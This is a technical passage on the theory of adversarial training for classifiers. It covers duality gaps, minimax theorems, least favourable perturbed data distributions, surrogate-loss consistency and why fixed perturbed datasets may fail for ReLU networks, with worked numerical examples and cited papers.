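Even an attack that finds the maximum training loss may fail to find a misclassified input. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Maximizing it minimizes p, but users care about whether another class gets a higher probability than the correct one.

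*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) shows that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause a classification error, even when another perturbation would. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can choose between two perturbations. Under the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. Under the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 under the first and 0.71 under the second, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, although only the second causes an error.

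Using cross-entropy for both players can still guarantee robustness, although their abstract says it "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below log 2, no allowed perturbation causes an error. Minimising the robust loss works towards this guarantee, but until training reaches it, the updates may go towards reducing the loss on inputs that the model already classifies correctly.

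Robey and colleagues instead give the players different objectives. The adversary maximises the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one,

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ),

over all perturbations δ and all wrong classes j, where f_j is the network's score for class j and y is the correct class. A positive maximum means that the perturbation causes an error, and otherwise no allowed perturbation does. The model then minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation found. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the adversary's gain is not the model's loss.

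Maximising the margin instead of the cross-entropy weakens the case for treating the perturbation as fixed. The implicit term vanished earlier because the adversary maximised the same function that the model minimised. A perturbation that maximises the margin need not maximise cross-entropy, so the slope of the cross-entropy in δ may not be zero there, and the implicit term can be nonzero even when the attack is exact. This problem does not arise with two classes, because cross-entropy then increases with the margin.

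Their attack, BETA, makes a separate attempt for each wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10, and keeps the one with the largest margin. On nine highly robust networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's. They also compared training with BETA to training with PGD, using ten attack steps for both, and tested the networks with ten-step PGD. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% over the rest of training, a decline known as robust overfitting. The BETA-trained network's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatched objective causes robust overfitting, but stopping PGD training at its best checkpoint gave slightly higher accuracy than BETA without changing the objective.

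## When one fixed set of perturbed data would be enough

One fixed set of perturbed data would be enough only if the adversary loses nothing by moving first, because whoever makes the set must choose the perturbations before the model trains on them.

### Weak duality and saddle points

Moving first can never help the adversary. For any loss g(θ, δ),

max over δ of [min over θ of g(θ, δ)] ≤ min over θ of [max over δ of g(θ, δ)].

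To see why, take any model θ′ and perturbation δ′. The lowest loss on δ′ is at most g(θ′, δ′), which is at most the highest loss for θ′. Since θ′ and δ′ were arbitrary, the highest loss that the adversary can guarantee by moving first is at most the lowest loss that the model can guarantee by moving first. This inequality is called weak duality, and it does not require convexity or smoothness. The difference between its two sides is the duality gap. For the earlier loss 2θδ − θ², the left side is −1 and the right side is 0, so the gap is 1.

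A saddle point is a pair (θ*, δ*) for which

g(θ*, δ) ≤ g(θ*, δ*) ≤ g(θ, δ*) for every θ and δ.

The left inequality means that δ* is a worst-case perturbation for θ*, and the right one means that θ* minimizes the ordinary training loss when the perturbation is fixed at δ*. So if δ stands for the perturbations of a whole training set, a saddle point gives a fixed perturbed dataset on which a robust model also minimizes the ordinary training loss.

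Saddle points exist whenever the gap is zero and both sides attain their optimum. Let V be the common value, θ* any model with the lowest robust loss, and δ* any perturbation that is best for an adversary who moves first. Then

V = min over θ of g(θ, δ*) ≤ g(θ*, δ*) ≤ φ(θ*) = V,

so all the terms are equal and the pair is a saddle point. Every robust model is thus a best ordinary model on every such δ*. The converse doesn't follow, because other models may do equally well on δ*.

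When the adversary moves first by choosing a distribution of perturbed data, its best choice is called the least favourable distribution, a term from statistics. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) defines a prior, meaning a distribution over the unknown state of the world, as least favourable if a minimax procedure is optimal under it. Other procedures may also be optimal under the same prior.

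### Sion's minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved that the gap is zero when each player chooses proportions from a finite list of options and the loss is linear in each player's proportions. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended this to a much larger class of losses. His theorem requires both players to choose from convex sets, at least one of them compact, and it places two conditions on the loss:

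- For each δ, the loss is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in θ.
- For each θ, the loss is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in δ.

Quasi-convexity means that the loss at any model between two others is at most the larger of their losses. Quasi-concavity means that the loss at any perturbation between two others is at least the smaller of their losses. These conditions are weaker than convexity and concavity. Semicontinuity allows jumps in only one direction, and a continuous loss is both upper and lower semicontinuous. If the sets of models and perturbations are also both compact, a saddle point exists.

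*Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) shows where each condition matters. Suppose every model has a loss above some level a on at least one of two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. An adversary who chooses after seeing the model can then always push the loss above a. Komiya shows that, under the theorem's conditions, some single perturbation between δ₁ and δ₂ gives every model a loss above a, so the adversary could have chosen it in advance.

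Suppose there were no such perturbation. Then for each δ between δ₁ and δ₂, some models would do well, meaning that their loss is at most a. By quasi-concavity, each of these models would also do well on either δ₁ or δ₂, but not on both. By quasi-convexity, the models that do well on a given δ form a connected set, so they must all do well on δ₁ or all do well on δ₂. As δ moves from δ₁ to δ₂, this set would have to switch from models that do well on δ₁ to models that do well on δ₂, which semicontinuity rules out. Komiya then extends the result from two perturbations to any finite number by induction, and compactness reduces the general case to a finite one.

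For the loss 2θδ − θ², the argument fails at the step that requires a connected set. With a = −0.5 and δ = 0, the models with a loss of at most a are those with θ below about −0.71 or above about 0.71. Those on the left do well against δ = 1, and those on the right do well against δ = −1. Because the set is in two pieces, it can contain both kinds of model without a point where one kind changes to the other.

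Sion also shows that semicontinuity is necessary. Let θ and δ lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 0 if θ = 0 and δ < ½ or if θ = 1 and δ ≥ ½, and 1 otherwise. A model that moves second can always choose an endpoint with loss 0, while an adversary who moves second can always reach a loss of 1. Changing the loss to 1 at θ = 1 and δ = ½ closes this gap, because δ = ½ then gives every model a loss of 1. ReLU networks are continuous, so this problem does not arise for them with the usual losses.

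### Closing a gap by mixing perturbations

Take the loss

g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)²,

with δ between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is the endpoint farther from θ, so φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)². The lowest robust loss is 1, at θ = 0. If the adversary must first commit to a single δ, the model sets θ = δ and the loss is 0, so the gap is 1. Sion's theorem does not apply because the loss is convex in δ, not quasi-concave.

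Now let the dataset contain several perturbed copies in chosen proportions. With equal numbers of copies at δ = 1 and δ = −1, the average loss is

½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ + 1)² = θ² + 1.

Its minimum is 1, at θ = 0. The gap has closed, and ordinary training on this fixed dataset recovers the robust model.

More generally, if the copies have mean m and variance s², the average loss is (θ − m)² + s². Setting θ = m removes the first term, so an adversary who moves first can guarantee a loss of only s². The largest possible variance on this interval is 1, which only an equal mixture of −1 and 1 attains. The proportions therefore matter as well as the perturbations. With 60% of the copies at 1 and 40% at −1, ordinary training gives θ = 0.2, whose robust loss is 1.44.

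The average loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so mixing satisfies the conditions on the adversary's side of Sion's theorem whenever the loss is continuous and the set of perturbations is compact. On the model's side, the average loss must be quasi-convex in the weights for every mixture. A quasi-convex loss on each perturbation does not guarantee this. For example, √|θ − 1| and √|θ + 1| are each quasi-convex, but their average has separate minima at −1 and 1. An average of convex losses is convex, however, so mixtures close the duality gap for logistic regression and other models with a convex loss.

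In the smooth convex case, the right proportions make the gradients average to zero at a robust optimum. At θ = 0, the gradient of (θ − δ)² is −2 for δ = 1 and 2 for δ = −1, so the two perturbations get equal weight. For a model with p weights and no limits on them, this takes at most p + 1 perturbed copies of the training set.

Adversarial training on a convex loss finds these proportions by itself. If training starts at θ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the first two attacks return δ = −1, and later attacks alternate between 1 and −1. Of the first ten attacks, six are at −1 and four at 1, and the lowest ordinary loss on those ten saved attacks is 0.96. After 100 attacks, 51 are at −1 and 49 at 1, and the lowest loss is 0.9996, close to the robust optimum of 1.

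The earlier convergence bound for convex losses explains this. For weights in a bounded region, the bound also limits how far the lowest average loss on the saved attacks can fall below the lowest robust loss. The collection therefore approaches a least favourable distribution if the step size is small enough and training runs long enough. But building the collection this way takes a full run of adversarial training, so it saves no computation.

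### Equal values do not guarantee recovery

Even with a zero duality gap, training on the least favourable data may fail to produce a robust model. The loss g(θ, δ) = θδ, with both variables between −1 and 1, was used earlier as a counterexample on descent. It is linear in each variable, so it meets all of Sion's conditions. The robust loss is |θ|, which has a minimum of 0 at θ = 0. If the adversary chooses δ first, the lowest loss the model can reach is −|δ|, which is highest at δ = 0. Both values are 0, so the gap is zero, and (0, 0) is a saddle point.

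But at δ = 0 the loss is zero for every θ. So θ = 1 minimizes the ordinary loss on the saddle perturbation, even though its robust loss is 1, the highest possible. Gradient descent on this data would leave θ at its initial value.

Mixtures do not help here, just as they did not help for 2θδ − θ². If the mean of δ is zero, every model is optimal. Otherwise, ordinary training moves θ to −1 or 1, so no fixed dataset makes θ = 0 the only optimum.

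Recovery is certain if the least favourable data have only one best ordinary model, because a robust model must be among the best ordinary models for those data. Adding weight decay to the example makes the best ordinary model unique. With the loss θδ + 0.05θ², the robust optimum and the saddle perturbation remain θ = 0 and δ = 0, but the loss on the fixed data is now 0.05θ², which has a single minimum. Recovery is still sensitive to errors in the data. If the stored perturbation is 0.01 instead of 0, ordinary training gives θ = −0.1.

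The same problem can occur in logistic regression. In the earlier example, the input is (1, 0.05) with label 1, the adversary may move each coordinate by up to 0.1, and the best second weight is w₂ = 0. Suppose training also limits the size of the weights. In one least favourable dataset, the input becomes (0.9, 0). Because the second coordinate is zero, the loss doesn't depend on w₂, and ordinary training may leave it at any value.

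Another least favourable dataset puts a quarter of the copies at (0.9, 0.15) and the rest at (0.9, −0.05). The mean is again (0.9, 0), but any nonzero w₂ now raises the average loss, so ordinary training recovers w₂ = 0. An adversary who moves first can therefore get the same value from two datasets, even though training on only one of them leads to the robust model.

### The distributions an adversary can reach

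Neural networks are generally not convex in their weights, but strong duality (a zero duality gap) can still hold if the model may be any function of the input. Let P₀ be the distribution of inputs with label −1 and P₁ the distribution of inputs with label +1. In the theorems for this case, the adversary replaces them with distributions P₀′ and P₁′, each within ε of the original in the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

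To define this distance, consider all the ways of moving probability to turn P into P′. Each is a coupling, a joint distribution of original points x and new points x′. Then

W∞(P, P′) = the smallest achievable value of the greatest distance ‖x − x′‖,

ignoring moves with probability zero. Moving 1% of the probability by 100 units and leaving the rest in place may give an average distance of 1, but the greatest distance is 100. The limit W∞ ≤ ε therefore applies to each input, like the usual limit on an attack. A coupling may also split one input among several destinations, so mixtures are already included.

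For any function f, suitable measurability conditions give

the average over P of [the maximum of f(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] = the supremum over P′ of [the average of f over P′],

where P′ ranges over all distributions with W∞(P, P′) ≤ ε. A supremum is a maximum that may be approached without being reached. With f as the loss of a fixed model, the left side is the average robust loss. The right side is the highest ordinary loss on any distribution that the adversary can reach. This equality turns the attack on separate inputs into a choice of one perturbed data distribution.

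### Duality for classification error

Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, study binary classification with error itself as the loss. The classifier chooses the region A of the input space where it predicts +1, and A can be any region whose probability can be measured. The adversary chooses the perturbed distributions P₀′ and P₁′. Pydi and Jog prove that the duality gap is zero and that both players have optimal choices, so the lowest robust error equals the lowest ordinary error on one fixed pair of perturbed distributions.

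Sion's theorem does not give this result directly, since there is no natural way to average two regions and obtain another region. Pydi and Jog instead use a property of the adversary's power. Write v(A) for the highest probability that the adversary can place in a region A. Then

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Huber and Strassen used this property in 1973 for robust hypothesis testing, where the aim is to decide between two sets of possible distributions. Their theory gives conditions under which a least favourable pair of distributions exists. Buja's later work on the comparison of experiments started from this theory.

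When the labels are equally common, Pydi and Jog give a formula for the lowest robust error. Pair the inputs of the two classes so that as many pairs as possible are no more than 2ε apart. If D is the share of pairs that remain farther apart, the lowest robust error is

(1 − D)/2.

The adversary can move both members of a close pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong.

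Suppose the inputs are single numbers that follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 for label −1 and at 1 for label +1. Let ε = 0.5. The least favourable attack moves each class by 0.5 towards the other, so the centres become −0.5 and 0.5. A threshold at zero has an ordinary error of 30.9% on this fixed data. Its robust error on the original data is also 30.9%, because the same shift is the worst attack on this threshold. D is about 0.383 here, so the formula also gives 30.9%.

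Pydi and Jog extend the zero-gap result to more general spaces in which every two points have a midpoint, but an optimal region may not exist there. They consider it unclear how far their results on the game apply beyond two classes and classification error.

### Duality for surrogate losses

Training usually minimises a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, rather than classification error, because the error changes in jumps. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves duality for surrogate losses. The model is a function f whose sign gives the predicted label. An input x with label +1 has loss ℓ(f(x)), and one with label −1 has loss ℓ(−f(x)). The loss ℓ must be nonnegative, lower semicontinuous and non-increasing, and must approach zero as its argument tends to infinity, but it need not be convex.

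Write P′ = P₀′ + P₁′ for the perturbed data as a whole, and η′(x) for the share of label +1 among perturbed inputs at x. The ordinary loss at x is then proportional to

C(η′(x), f(x)) = η′(x) · ℓ(f(x)) + (1 − η′(x)) · ℓ(−f(x)).

If f can be any measurable function, its value at one input places no restriction on its value at another. The best ordinary model therefore minimises this expression separately at each x. Let C*(η) be the minimum for a given share η. The strong duality theorem is

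the lowest average robust loss over all f = the supremum over allowed P₀′ and P₁′ of [the total of C*(η′(x)) over P′].

Frank and Niles-Weed prove it by treating the losses on the two labels as separate functions, h₁ = ℓ(f) and h₀ = ℓ(−f). They relax the link between these functions, requiring only that the combined loss at each x be at least C*(η) for every η. The relaxed problem is convex even if ℓ is not, so a standard duality theorem applies. They then show that the relaxation does not lower the minimum.

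They also prove that optimal choices exist for both players, if f may take infinite values. The *complementary slackness* conditions identify these choices. A function f* has the lowest robust loss, and a pair P₀*, P₁* is least favourable, exactly when two conditions hold together:

- The average of ℓ(f*) over P₁* equals the average over P₁ of the maximum of ℓ(f*(x + δ)). The same equality holds for ℓ(−f*) with P₀* and P₀.
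- f*(x) minimises C(η*(x), ·) at almost every x under P* = P₀* + P₁*, where η* is the share of label +1 under P₀* and P₁*.

Under the first condition, the fixed distributions are an optimal attack on f*, and under the second, f* is a best ordinary model on those distributions. Together, the two conditions define a saddle point.

In the example with ε = 0.5 and the logistic loss, the best ordinary model is the logarithm of the odds of label +1, which on the shifted data is f*(x) = x. Because f* increases with x, the worst attack moves inputs with label +1 down by 0.5 and inputs with label −1 up by 0.5. These same shifts produced the shifted data. Both conditions hold, so f* is robust. On the original data, the best ordinary model is 2x, which has the same threshold but is twice as steep, so the fixed perturbations change what the model learns.

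The conditions hold for any robust function and any least favourable pair of distributions, so one fixed attack is optimal against all robust functions. Frank and Niles-Weed offer this as a possible explanation for transfer attacks, in which perturbations made against one network also fool another. They also find least favourable distributions that are optimal for all the surrogate losses they consider, but leave how to compute them as an open problem.

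It is also not always clear whether one perturbed copy per input is enough. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a result that one copy is enough when the data have a density and the attack limit uses a norm such as Euclidean length. They leave the question open for the usual limit on each pixel. In practice, they suggest updating the model and the perturbations together rather than making a dataset once.

### Best ordinary models that are not robust

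A model with the lowest ordinary loss on the least favourable data is guaranteed to satisfy only the second of Frank and Niles-Weed's conditions. We still have to check that the fixed data are a worst-case attack on that model.

If we increase ε to 1.5 in the example with two normal distributions, the adversary can move each class by 1, so that both are centred at 0 and are indistinguishable. Every classifier has an error of 50% on these fixed, least favourable data. A classifier that always gives the same answer also has a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest possible, but a threshold at zero has a robust error of 69.1%. Training on the fixed data can't favour the better classifier, which is the failure of θδ in a classification problem.

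Rare inputs cause another failure, even when the fixed data separate the classes. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5 and the threshold at zero, suppose the classifier's answer is reversed at the isolated points ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5, .... These points have probability zero, so the ordinary error on the fixed data stays at 30.9%. But the adversary can move every input to a point where the classifier is wrong, so the robust error is 100%.

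Frank and Niles-Weed handle this difficulty in their existence proof. Because the share η* is defined only up to sets of probability zero, they construct a version η̂ that is defined everywhere and behaves correctly under attack. Applying the pointwise minimiser to η̂ gives a robust function. Nothing in ordinary training favours this version over another with the same average loss.

For the logistic loss, requiring f to be continuous removes the problem if the fixed distribution gives some probability to every region of the input space. The best ordinary model, if continuous, then agrees with a robust model at points in every region, so attacks do no more damage to it than to the robust model. But a finite dataset leaves most of the space empty, so a continuous function can take bad values there without affecting the training loss.

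The guarantee is weakest when perfect robustness is possible. If inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, some function classifies all their allowed perturbations correctly, so the lowest robust error is zero. By weak duality, an adversary who moves first then cannot force any error, so every allowed dataset is least favourable, including the unperturbed data.

For example, suppose one input is at −1 with label −1, another is at 1 with label +1, and ε = 0.5. A threshold at 0.8 classifies both correctly, but the adversary can move the second input to 0.6. Training on the inputs moved to −0.5 and 0.5 rules out that threshold, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that is correct at both points and predicts −1 for every input above 1.2.

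Two photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than 2ε in at least one pixel, so a training set of images can easily meet the separation condition. For unrestricted functions, duality then holds but gives no reason to prefer adversarial examples to the original images.

### Uniqueness and consistency

Minimising a robust surrogate loss does not always minimise robust error either, even if the attacks are exact and regenerated. A surrogate is *adversarially consistent* if every sequence of functions that approaches the lowest robust surrogate loss also approaches the lowest robust error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows that far fewer losses are adversarially consistent than are consistent in ordinary classification.

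*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) restates their criterion as C*(½) < ℓ(0). This means that when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero output must have a lower expected loss than an output of zero. No convex loss meets this criterion, because the average of ℓ(α) and ℓ(−α) is never below ℓ(0).

When ε = 1.5, functions can approach the lowest robust loss without approaching the lowest robust error. With the logistic loss, the function f = 0 has the lowest robust loss, log 2. Frank considers functions that equal 1/n at the single point x = 1 and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, their robust loss approaches log 2, but their classifications never change. The adversary can cause every input with label +1 to be classified as −1, and can move inputs with label −1 that are within 1.5 of x = 1 to that point, where they are classified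 as +1. The robust error is therefore about 65.4% for every n, compared with the optimum of 50%.

A convex loss may still be consistent for a particular data distribution. Frank proves that, when the data have a density, common convex losses such as the logistic loss are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, in the sense that all optimal regions are equivalent. Two optimal regions A₁ and A₂ are equivalent if every region that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies within A₁ ∪ A₂ is also optimal.

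This condition holds exactly when η* equals ½ with probability zero under the least favourable distributions. In the example with equal variances, it holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the centres. For two normal distributions with the same centre and different variances, it holds for every ε. But Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive ε, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique.

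If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent. Minimising the robust loss then leads to perfect robustness, even though minimising the loss on the least favourable data need not. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) extends this work from limits to bounds that relate excess surrogate loss to excess classification error.

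### Several classes and unrestricted functions

Most image classifiers distinguish more than two classes. In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022), García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim rewrite the robust problem as matching several distributions, one for each class. Solving this problem and its dual gives the optimal robust classifier and the optimal strategy for the adversary. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023), they prove that measurable robust classifiers exist in three versions of the problem. Frank left open which surrogate losses are consistent when there are more than two classes.

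The number of possible matches among classes grows very quickly. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) therefore leave out matches that involve many classes at once, and report that this does little harm. They use the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to compute lower bounds on robust error that hold for every classifier.

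All these results allow any measurable classifier, so it may assign values to different inputs independently. A ReLU network of fixed size can represent only some of these functions. The lower bounds still apply to it, but its lowest robust error may be higher, and the theorems do not guarantee that there is a fixed distribution on which its lowest ordinary error is equally high.

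## Why the duality results do not cover a ReLU network of fixed size

The duality theorems above allow any function, but a ReLU network of fixed size must use the same weights at every input. This restriction can create a duality gap even for a single unit.

### A duality gap with one ReLU unit

Suppose the adversary can present one of two inputs, δ = 1 or δ = −1, and the model should give a high output for both. The model is a single unit with a weight θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is

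g(θ, δ) = 1 − ReLU(θδ).

The unit outputs 0 at δ = −1 when θ is positive and at δ = 1 when θ is negative. The adversary can therefore always make the output 0, which gives a loss of 1, so the robust loss is 1 for every θ.

If the adversary moves first, it can put a share p of the data at δ = 1 and the rest at δ = −1. The model's average loss is then 1 − p if it chooses θ = 1 and p if it chooses θ = −1, and no other θ gives a loss below the smaller of these. The adversary does best with p = ½, where the model's lowest average loss is ½, so the duality gap is also ½.

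On the half-and-half data, the average loss is 1 − |θ|/2. Ordinary training pushes θ to 1 or −1, depending on θ's initial value, and the training loss falls to ½. The worst-case loss of either model is still 1.

Every θ is equally robust here, so training on fixed data does no harm. That changes if we add weight decay of 0.1θ². The robust loss becomes 1 + 0.1θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Adversarial training reaches this minimum. Starting from θ = 0.5, the attack keeps returning δ = −1, where the unit is off, so only the weight decay has a gradient and θ shrinks towards 0.

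No fixed dataset has θ = 0 as its best ordinary model. At least half of the data is at one of the two inputs. If that input is δ = 1, and p is the share of data there, the average loss for positive θ is 1 − pθ + 0.1θ², which keeps falling until θ = 1. The best ordinary model is always θ = 1 or θ = −1, where the robust loss is at its highest, 1.1.

Without the weight decay, there are two ways to get below a worst-case loss of 1. One is to choose at random between θ = 1 and θ = −1 for each prediction, so that the unit is on half of the time at either input. The other is to use two units, with weights 1 and −1, and add their outputs:

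| Model | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, θ = 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| One unit, θ = −1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Random choice between them | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Two units, weights 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two units, both weights 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For networks with two units, the duality gap is zero, because every such network has an average loss of at least 0 on the half-and-half data. But a network whose units both have weight 1 also averages 0, since its loss of −1 at one input offsets its loss of 1 at the other. Training on the fixed data may therefore return a model with the highest robust loss. A loss that cannot fall below zero would break this tie by raising the average in the last row to ½.

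### The set of models, not the kinks

The one-unit loss is linear in the unit's output and in the proportions of the data, so Sion's theorem would apply if the set of models were convex. Each model can be written as its pair of outputs at δ = 1 and δ = −1. As θ varies, these pairs trace an L shape from (1, 0) to (0, 0) to (0, 1). The set is not convex because the midpoint of the two ends, (½, ½), is not on the L.

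Removing the kink leaves the gap at ½. The squared unit ReLU(θδ)² has a continuous gradient, but its outputs trace the same L shape. The robust loss is still 1 for every θ, and the average loss on the half-and-half data is 1 − θ²/2.

Kinks also create no duality gap when the loss is convex in the weights and the adversary can mix perturbations. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* without assuming a gradient in the weights. They require a convex set of weights and a loss that is bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the input. For example, the loss |θ − δ| is the sum of two ReLU units and has a kink at θ = δ. With θ between −1 and 1 and δ equal to 1 or −1, the lowest robust loss is 1, at θ = 0. Data split equally between δ = 1 and δ = −1 also give a loss of 1, so there is no gap. However, as with the earlier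 loss θδ, every θ does equally well on these data.

The size of the gap depends on how far the set of models is from convex. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, measure this distance by a number α. For any weighted average of two models in the set, the set must contain a model whose output is within α of that average at every input.

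If the same holds for averages of any number of models, α limits the duality gap. Let H be the set of models and H̄ the set of all their averages. Suppose the loss is convex in the model's output and changes by at most M times any change in that output. Then

lowest robust loss in H
≤ lowest robust loss in H̄ + Mα
= highest loss that a first-moving adversary can force on H̄ + Mα
≤ highest loss that a first-moving adversary can force on H + Mα.

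The first step replaces the best average with a nearby model in H. The equality follows from the minimax theorem, which applies because H̄ is convex and the adversary can mix perturbations. The last step holds because every model in H is also in H̄. The gap is therefore at most Mα.

In the one-unit example, M is 1. The average (½, ½) differs from every single unit by at least ½ at one of the inputs, so α is ½ and the bound equals the actual gap. For a larger network, the bound is useful only if α is small, which a fixed architecture does not guarantee.

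Robey and colleagues use α for a different kind of duality. They minimise the robust loss while keeping the loss on clean data below a limit ρ. In the dual problem, a penalty on the clean loss replaces the limit, and training adjusts its weight. They prove that the values of the two problems differ by at most Mα plus a sampling error. In both problems, the adversary moves after the model, so the theorem doesn't justify training on a fixed dataset. They also assume that the network is differentiable in its weights and inputs, but a ReLU network is not.

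Another result in their paper sounds closer to the dataset claim. It describes adversarial training as ordinary learning over a distribution of perturbations, with density

λ(δ) = max(g(θ, δ) − μ, 0)/γ,

where μ is a threshold on the loss and γ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This density favours perturbations with a high loss and ignores those below the threshold. But it depends on θ, so the distribution changes with every weight update.

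Robey and colleagues' algorithm, DALE, samples new perturbations against the current model throughout training. On CIFAR-10, one version reached 85.0% accuracy on clean images and 50.1% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for ordinary PGD training. These results are evidence that DALE regenerates attacks in a better way, but not that attacks can be stored and reused.

### Choosing a network at random

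A randomised classifier draws its weights from a distribution each time it makes a prediction. Its expected loss is linear in that distribution, however the loss of an individual network depends on its weights. Randomising therefore makes the model's side of the game convex, just as mixing perturbed copies does for the adversary's side.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero when the model can use a distribution of weights, under the same conditions on the loss as before but without convexity in the weights. Classification error meets these conditions for any network that is continuous in its input, including a ReLU network, if an output exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The adversary always has an optimal distribution of perturbed data. The model has an optimal distribution of weights if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them.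 Otherwise, it can still get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

They illustrate the theorem with inputs on a line. Half of the data have label −1 and lie at 0. The rest have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 in equal numbers. The adversary can move each input by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only above ½, and the other only below −½. Each has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can move the inputs with label +1 to 0 and those with label −1 to wherever the classifier predicts +1. A random choice between the classifiers lowers the robust error to 75%, because moving an input with label −1 can fool only one of them. The example considers only these two classifiers. A classifier that always predicts +1 would have a robust error of 50%.

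The benefit of randomizing depends on the adversary choosing the perturbation before the model draws θ. In the one-unit example, an adversary who knew whether the model had drawn θ = 1 or θ = −1 could always switch the unit off, and the loss would return to 1.

The theorem guarantees that there is a fixed data distribution on which the lowest ordinary loss equals the lowest robust loss of any randomised classifier. It does not guarantee that training on this distribution finds the randomised classifier with the lowest robust loss. On fixed data, the average loss of a random mixture is never below the loss of its best member, so mixing gives ordinary training no advantage. On the half-and-half data, θ = 1 alone and the random choice both have a loss of ½, but the worst-case loss of θ = 1 is twice that of the random choice.

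To train a mixture, Meunier and colleagues repeatedly generated new attacks against the whole mixture. They trained up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and adjusted the probability of choosing each one. The mixtures' robust accuracy was a little over 1 percentage point higher than a single network's. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and consider it too early for firm conclusions.

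### Using a wider network

Two units can compute the average of two one-unit models without randomness. With weights ½ and −½, their combined output is ½ at both inputs, which is the point missing from the L shape. The same construction works for any architecture, since placing K networks side by side and averaging their outputs gives one network about K times as large.

*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to prove an approximate minimax theorem for games in which both players choose neural networks. The payoff need not be convex or concave in the weights, but it must be linear in what each network represents, such as a function or a probability distribution. The proof first applies Sion's theorem to all averages of networks. It then shows that an average of a limited number of networks comes close to the equilibrium,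 and finally represents that average as one larger network.

Reaching an approximate equilibrium requires networks much larger than their opponents. Ignoring constants, a logarithm and a term that depends on the weight limit, a pair of networks with p parameters each can reach an equilibrium with error e against all opponents with up to e√p parameters. For an error of 0.1 against opponents with 1,000 parameters, each network would need about 100 million parameters.

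The two players' networks are also larger than the models that the guarantee covers. In the one-unit example, every one-unit model has a loss of at least ½ on the half-and-half data, and the two-unit average achieves a robust loss of ½. These values match, but they are for models of different sizes. A two-unit model trained on the same data can reach a loss of 0, and the table shows that it may do so without being robust.

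The theorem does not directly cover adversarial examples either. Gidel and colleagues consider games such as generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. Their adversary is a ReLU network that turns a single random number into a sample, whereas an attack on a classifier changes each input within a limit. Cross-entropy is also convex rather than linear in the classifier's output. The general lesson about width still carries over, because a large network can represent an average of small ones. But the average of two large networks may again need a network twice as large, so the class of networks of a fixed size need not be convex, however wide they are.

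### A convex version of training

Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that a change of variables can make ordinary training convex for networks with one hidden layer. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) start from this result in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*. Each hidden unit is on for some training inputs and off for the others, and only finitely many of these patterns are possible. Once we fix a unit's pattern, its outputs on the training inputs are linear in its weights.

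The convex problem therefore gives every pattern its own weight vectors, one for a unit that adds to the output and one for a unit that subtracts from it. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern. If the loss is convex in the output, training uses weight decay, and the network is wide enough, the convex problem has the same minimum as the original one. For n training inputs, n + 1 hidden units are always enough. In the one-unit example, a positive and a negative weight produce different patterns, so the convex problem can use both at once, and a network with one unit is too narrow to match it.

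The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. For 40 points in the plane, the theoretical limit is 11,239. Bai and colleagues therefore sample the patterns, and in the 40-point test, 128 were enough to get consistently low losses. They also trained a network to tell handwritten 2s from 8s, using 24 patterns and a faster solver. The network reached 98.90% test accuracy in 802 seconds, while ordinary gradient training reached 98.86% in 74 seconds.

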